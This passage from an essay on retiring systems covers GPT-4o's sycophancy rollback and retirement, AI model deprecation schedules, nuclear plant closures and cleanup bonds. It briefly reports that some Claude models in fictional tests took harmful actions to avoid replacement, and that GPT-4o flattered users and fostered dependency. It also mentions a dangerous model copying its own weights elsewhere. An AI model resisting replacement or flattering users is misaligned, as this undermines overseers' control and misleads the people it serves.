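The famous cases therefore give the inertia view only limited support. Robodebt shows how long an institution can resist cancelling a system, but researchers are much more likely to hear about a five-year fight than about a tool like SoKAT. But bad systems that nobody has exposed would support the view, and no one knows how many there are.

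Most of the documented systems probably never had preset withdrawal criteria, so on the design view, these cases aren't evidence that such criteria fail. A fairer test would be to ask the agency responsible for each system in the federal inventory, retired or still running, whether the system had a written condition for withdrawal and whether that condition had been met.

The hospital probably can't rely on outsiders to do the committee's job. Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms in consumer products were dropped sooner than those that organizations used on people who might not know about them. Patients rarely learn that a sepsis model has scored them, and a nurse tired of false alarms is more likely to mute them than to alert the press.

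## How reliance on a system affects its retirement

The campaigners in the previous section mostly wanted governments to drop algorithms, but in August 2025 thousands of people campaigned for OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, an older model it had just removed from ChatGPT. OpenAI restored it within days, then removed it again six months later despite a larger protest.

People usually come to depend on a system after launch, so a withdrawal criterion can be much harder to honor than it looked when it was written. Suppose a fifth of the nurses at the hospital leave each year, and their replacements learn only the alerts. After three years, about half the nurses (0.8³, or 51%) would still know the manual charts. Such reliance clearly makes withdrawal more expensive, but it is less clear whether it usually prevents withdrawal.

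### GPT-4o from rollback to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. On April 24, 2025, it began rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But no deployment test measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the update, so the company released it. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

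OpenAI's rollback followed a risk finding rather than a written criterion. It was easy because the company still had the previous version and nobody had used the new one for more than a few days. Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, but that promise doesn't cover models that people already use.

OpenAI had published no date for the August removal. When GPT-5 came out on August 7, ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o with "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model would return for Plus subscribers. On August 12 he said all paying users had it again and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

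In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from that week. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Of the 31 posts that used strong language such as "forced", 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Because that group is small and all 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts, this is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general, but it suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI had removed the model.

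Another removal that week went more quietly. On August 6, GitHub removed GPT-4o from the chat feature of Copilot, its programming assistant. GitHub's *Deprecation of GPT-4o in Copilot Chat* (2025) notes that the company had announced the change on May 8. GitHub doesn't seem to have reversed the removal. Ninety days' notice may have helped, but programmers were probably also less attached to the model.

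In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This was a partial withdrawal, aimed at the conversations where the risk seemed highest.

OpenAI (2026) set the final date on January 29, 2026, when it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models now had the warmth and creativity people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fifteen days was not "plenty of notice", but OpenAI kept to the date. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

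The 0.1% figure understates reliance on the model. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so if one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

The February protest was larger. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts under the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that nothing else was equivalent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), by its own account the first published study to measure claims that GPT-4o's successors were colder, concluded that empathy had not changed.

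| Step | Followed a published date? | Followed a risk finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback of the faulty update, April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Removal from ChatGPT, August 7, 2025 | No | No, it came with a product launch |
| Return for paying users, August 2025 | No | No, it followed protest |
| Switching of sensitive conversations, September 2025 | No | Yes |
| Retirement from ChatGPT, February 13, 2026 | Yes, with 15 days' notice | No, OpenAI gave product reasons |
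| End of business access, April 3, 2026 | Yes | No |

OpenAI kept GPT-4o in service both times it responded to risk, and it cited product reasons for retiring the model. Protest delayed the removal by 190 days. It succeeded when OpenAI had given no warning but failed once most users had moved on. The number of people who still depended on the model therefore probably mattered more than the number of protest posts.

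### Retirement dates for software developers

Developers connect their products to a model through an API, an interface for sending requests between programs, so a product can stop working when its model is retired. Patel (2026) posted *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* on Microsoft's support site to ask which retirement date applied, needing to switch "before my prod goes down". The reply gave March 31, 2026 as the end date for standard deployments of GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, and October 1 for other kinds.

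The public schedules give a rough count of how often providers postpone such dates:

| Provider | Retirements on record | Postponements that are visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 75 models from 2023 to July 2026 | Up to three models |
| Anthropic | 20 models by December 2026 | Two models, by six days |
| Microsoft | No full count available | At least three for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15 months in all |

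OpenAI's *Deprecations* doesn't log date changes, so a postponement is visible only if a model appears twice with different dates. The programming model code-davinci-002 was due to shut down in March 2023, three days after the announcement, but appears again with a date in January 2024. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo also appears twice, as does a speech model if OpenAI's November 2026 schedule is counted. Some of these could be clerical errors.

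Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 20 retired models. In October 2025, Anthropic gave October 22 as the retirement date for two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, but retired them on October 28. The surviving copies of its schedule show no other delays, though they may not show a date that changed between copies.

Microsoft postponed its retirement dates much more. In June 2023 it expected the first version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to expire "no earlier than October 15th, 2023", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023). Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* (2024) records postponements to August and then October 2024, and a later version of the document gives January 27, 2025. Most of these dates were not deadlines, so moving them broke no promise. But the next version of the model had a firm date of October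 1, 2024, and Microsoft moved that to January as well. The delays might be because many of its cloud customers are large organizations that change software slowly.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to keep most of their retirement dates even though customers rely on the models. The companies benefit from retiring models on schedule, because every old model they keep running takes up computing capacity. In the override model, their loss from a withdrawal (W) is therefore probably negative.

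If anything, OpenAI and Anthropic have become quicker to retire models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires less. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would remove the remaining general-purpose versions of GPT-4o from the API on January 14. A user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that this came "without required notice". Anthropic promised six months' notice for most models in 2024. It now promises 60 days, and has given between 60 and 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025.

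Customers' reliance on a system therefore delays its retirement mainly when ignoring that reliance would hurt the company making the decision. Unlike these vendors, a hospital both uses the alert model and decides whether to withdraw it.

### What Anthropic keeps after retirement

A retired model may still be available to some people. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, the date it had announced six months earlier. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to the model and developers can request access. Anthropic kept the model available partly because many people were fond of it, and it has not promised to do the same for others. This is harmless for a model that nobody considers dangerous, but if Opus 3 had met a safety criterion for withdrawal, a schedule listing it as "retired" would be misleading.

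In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement and record any preferences, though it does not promise to act on them. One of its reasons is safety. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes these measures will make such behavior less likely.

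Keeping a model's weights makes it easier to withdraw the model, because the company can reverse the decision. It also means the company can bring the model back under pressure, as happened with GPT-4o. *On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should break its promise to keep the weights in a harder case, where a model is very dangerous and someone might steal the weights or the model might copy itself elsewhere. A reply suggests storing such weights offline, much as laboratories store smallpox. Anthropic could avoid having to break its promise by writing an exception for this case now.

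### Two nuclear exits

A power plant is a harder test of how reliance affects retirement than a chatbot, because a power shortage affects everyone. Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant, supplies about 9% of the state's power. In 2016 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, agreed with unions and environmental groups to close the two reactors when their licenses expired in 2024 and 2025. The company expected to need less of the plant's output as renewable power grew and customers moved to local suppliers. The state's utility regulator approved the closure in 2018.

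The need changed in August 2020, when a heat wave caused rolling blackouts. The next year the regulator ordered utilities to buy 11,500 megawatts of new capacity, partly to replace Diablo Canyon, but some of the projects ran late. In September 2022 the legislature voted to keep the plant's two reactors open until 2029 and 2030 and authorized a loan of up to $1.4 billion to the plant's owner. By the definitions used earlier, this was an extension. It came two years before the first closure deadline, when the state still lacked enough replacement power.

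Germany changed its plans for closing nuclear reactors more often. A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, but after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 it closed eight reactors and set fixed closure dates for the rest. The last three were due to close on December 31, 2022. When Russia cut gas supplies that year, the government let them run until April 15, 2023, and they closed that day, three and a half months late.

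Germany and California both faced an energy crisis in 2022, and in both places a reactor could run past its closure date only if the authorities acted. The three German reactors supplied about 6% of the country's electricity that year, not much less than Diablo Canyon's share in California. So the amount of reliance can't explain why Germany's extension lasted a few months and California's five years. Politics probably explains more of the difference, since the Greens, who had opposed nuclear power for decades, were part of Germany's government. The German plants' operators had also planned for closure and had not ordered new fuel.

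### Who pays for the exit

Nuclear operators in the United States have to show that they can pay for dismantling a reactor, usually by putting money into a trust fund that they can't use for ordinary business. They report on the fund to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at least every two years. But in 2012 the Government Accountability Office compared the commission's cost formula with detailed estimates for 12 reactors and found that for five of them, the formula covered only 57% to 76% of the expected cost.

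The required sum has been far too low for oil and gas wells on federal land. An operator posts a bond, which the government can use to plug the well and restore the site if the operator doesn't. GAO reported in 2019 that the bonds averaged $2,122 per well, while cleanup cost about $20,000 at the low end and $145,000 at the high end. Even at the low end, 84% of the bonds that GAO could link to wells were too small to cover cleanup.

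At those figures, an operator who abandons a cheap well loses a $2,122 bond but avoids a $20,000 bill, saving almost $18,000. Operators can do this by going bankrupt or by selling the well to a weaker company. They can also leave a well idle for years, saying that it may produce again. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum bond for a lease from $10,000, set in 1960, to $150,000.

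Stronger requirements seem to change behavior. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made it harder for operators to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Under the rule, small firms produced less and had substantially better environmental records, while most of the state's production was unaffected.

Money for dismantling a system doesn't replace what the system provides, though. Diablo Canyon's decommissioning fund, for example, couldn't supply electricity on a hot evening. The exit budget in the draft hospital clause covers the charts and the switchover because the hospital needs a working alternative more than it needs to delete the software.

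### Old computers and unfinished replacements

Government computer systems often stay in use because their replacements are late. In 2019 the U.S. Government Accountability Office examined ten critical federal systems that were between 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. Seven of the ten agencies had written plans to modernize their systems, but only two of those plans included milestones, a description of the work, and a decision about what to do with the old system.

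The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) still processes individual tax returns with the Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s. The IRS had aimed to replace it by 2030. GAO reported in January 2023 that the IRS had suspended two projects essential to the replacement because it had moved resources to other priorities, and that the new completion date was unknown.

Few people are attached to the Individual Master File, and tax officials would probably be glad to retire it, but they must keep processing returns until a replacement is ready. This kind of delay needs a different remedy from the delay in retiring GPT-4o, whose replacement was already running.

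### Four causes of delay

The cases involve at least four causes of delay, and a designer can deal with some of them much better than others:

| Cause | Example | What a designer can do in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | Individual Master File; Diablo Canyon | Build the fallback before launch or set its own earlier deadline, and test it regularly |
| No exit budget | Oil and gas wells | Collect the full cost while the system is still useful |
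| Attached users | GPT-4o | Give notice, stop adding users and help existing ones move |
| Changed need | Diablo Canyon; German reactors in 2022 | Decide who may grant an extension, for how long and on what evidence |

An exit budget is probably the easiest to arrange, since someone can estimate the cost and collect the money before launch. A fallback takes more work because it can deteriorate. California set a deadline for closing the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant but acted late on replacing its capacity. An earlier deadline for the replacement, with a penalty for missing it, would have exposed the problem while there was still time to fix it.

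Attachment is harder to prevent, but a provider can stop it from growing. In June 2024 OpenAI stopped accepting new users for an older version of GPT-4 with a larger memory, a year before shutting it down. If 10% of existing users leave each month and no one replaces them, 28% remain after a year. A hospital could similarly refuse to extend its alert model to new wards once precision fell below the warning threshold.

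The designer cannot plan for every change in need but can prevent people from presenting another cause of delay as a changed need. California's need for power had grown, but its replacement projects were also late, and an extension that only moves the closure date does not address those delays. Anyone requesting more time should therefore state which of the four causes applies and when it will end.

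### When reliance is a good reason to continue

People's dependence on a system is often evidence that it does them good, so retiring it as planned can harm them. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the closures after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this came from deaths due to air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power. Germany closed its nuclear plants almost on schedule, and by these estimates many people would have been better off if it had kept them open.

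A designer should take that objection seriously, though it is stronger for electricity than for GPT-4o. In the month GPT-4o was first removed, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports an argument that the campaign to save the model was a symptom of the problem, because the model was so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. Some users relied on it for ordinary creative work, so not every complaint is proof of harm. But when a system is suspected of making people dependent, their dependence isn't straightforward evidence in its favor.

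Abruptly removing a chatbot can hurt the people most at risk, such as those who have been using it for emotional support. OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back in August was therefore defensible, and switching models in sensitive conversations was a sensible way to reduce the risk in the meantime. OpenAI could have avoided much of the problem by announcing a retirement date in advance.

Reliance on a failing system is usually a better reason to delay its retirement than to keep it permanently. Suppose a hospital's alert model causes patients $1,000 of harm a day, and the nurses need 20 days to relearn how to work from charts. Switching the model off before they are ready would cause $3,000 of harm a day until they are. Keeping it on during the training causes $20,000 of harm, while switching it off immediately causes $60,000, so the hospital should wait. After day 20, the nurses no longer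 need the model, and each further day of use adds $1,000 of harm.

The hospital decides how long the training takes, so if it can keep the model until the nurses are ready, a ward that likes the model has a reason to train them slowly. Allowing federal agencies extensions to avoid interrupting services created the same problem. Before launch, when nobody yet depends on the model, the hospital could set the 20-day limit. It could then charge any overrun to the ward's budget.
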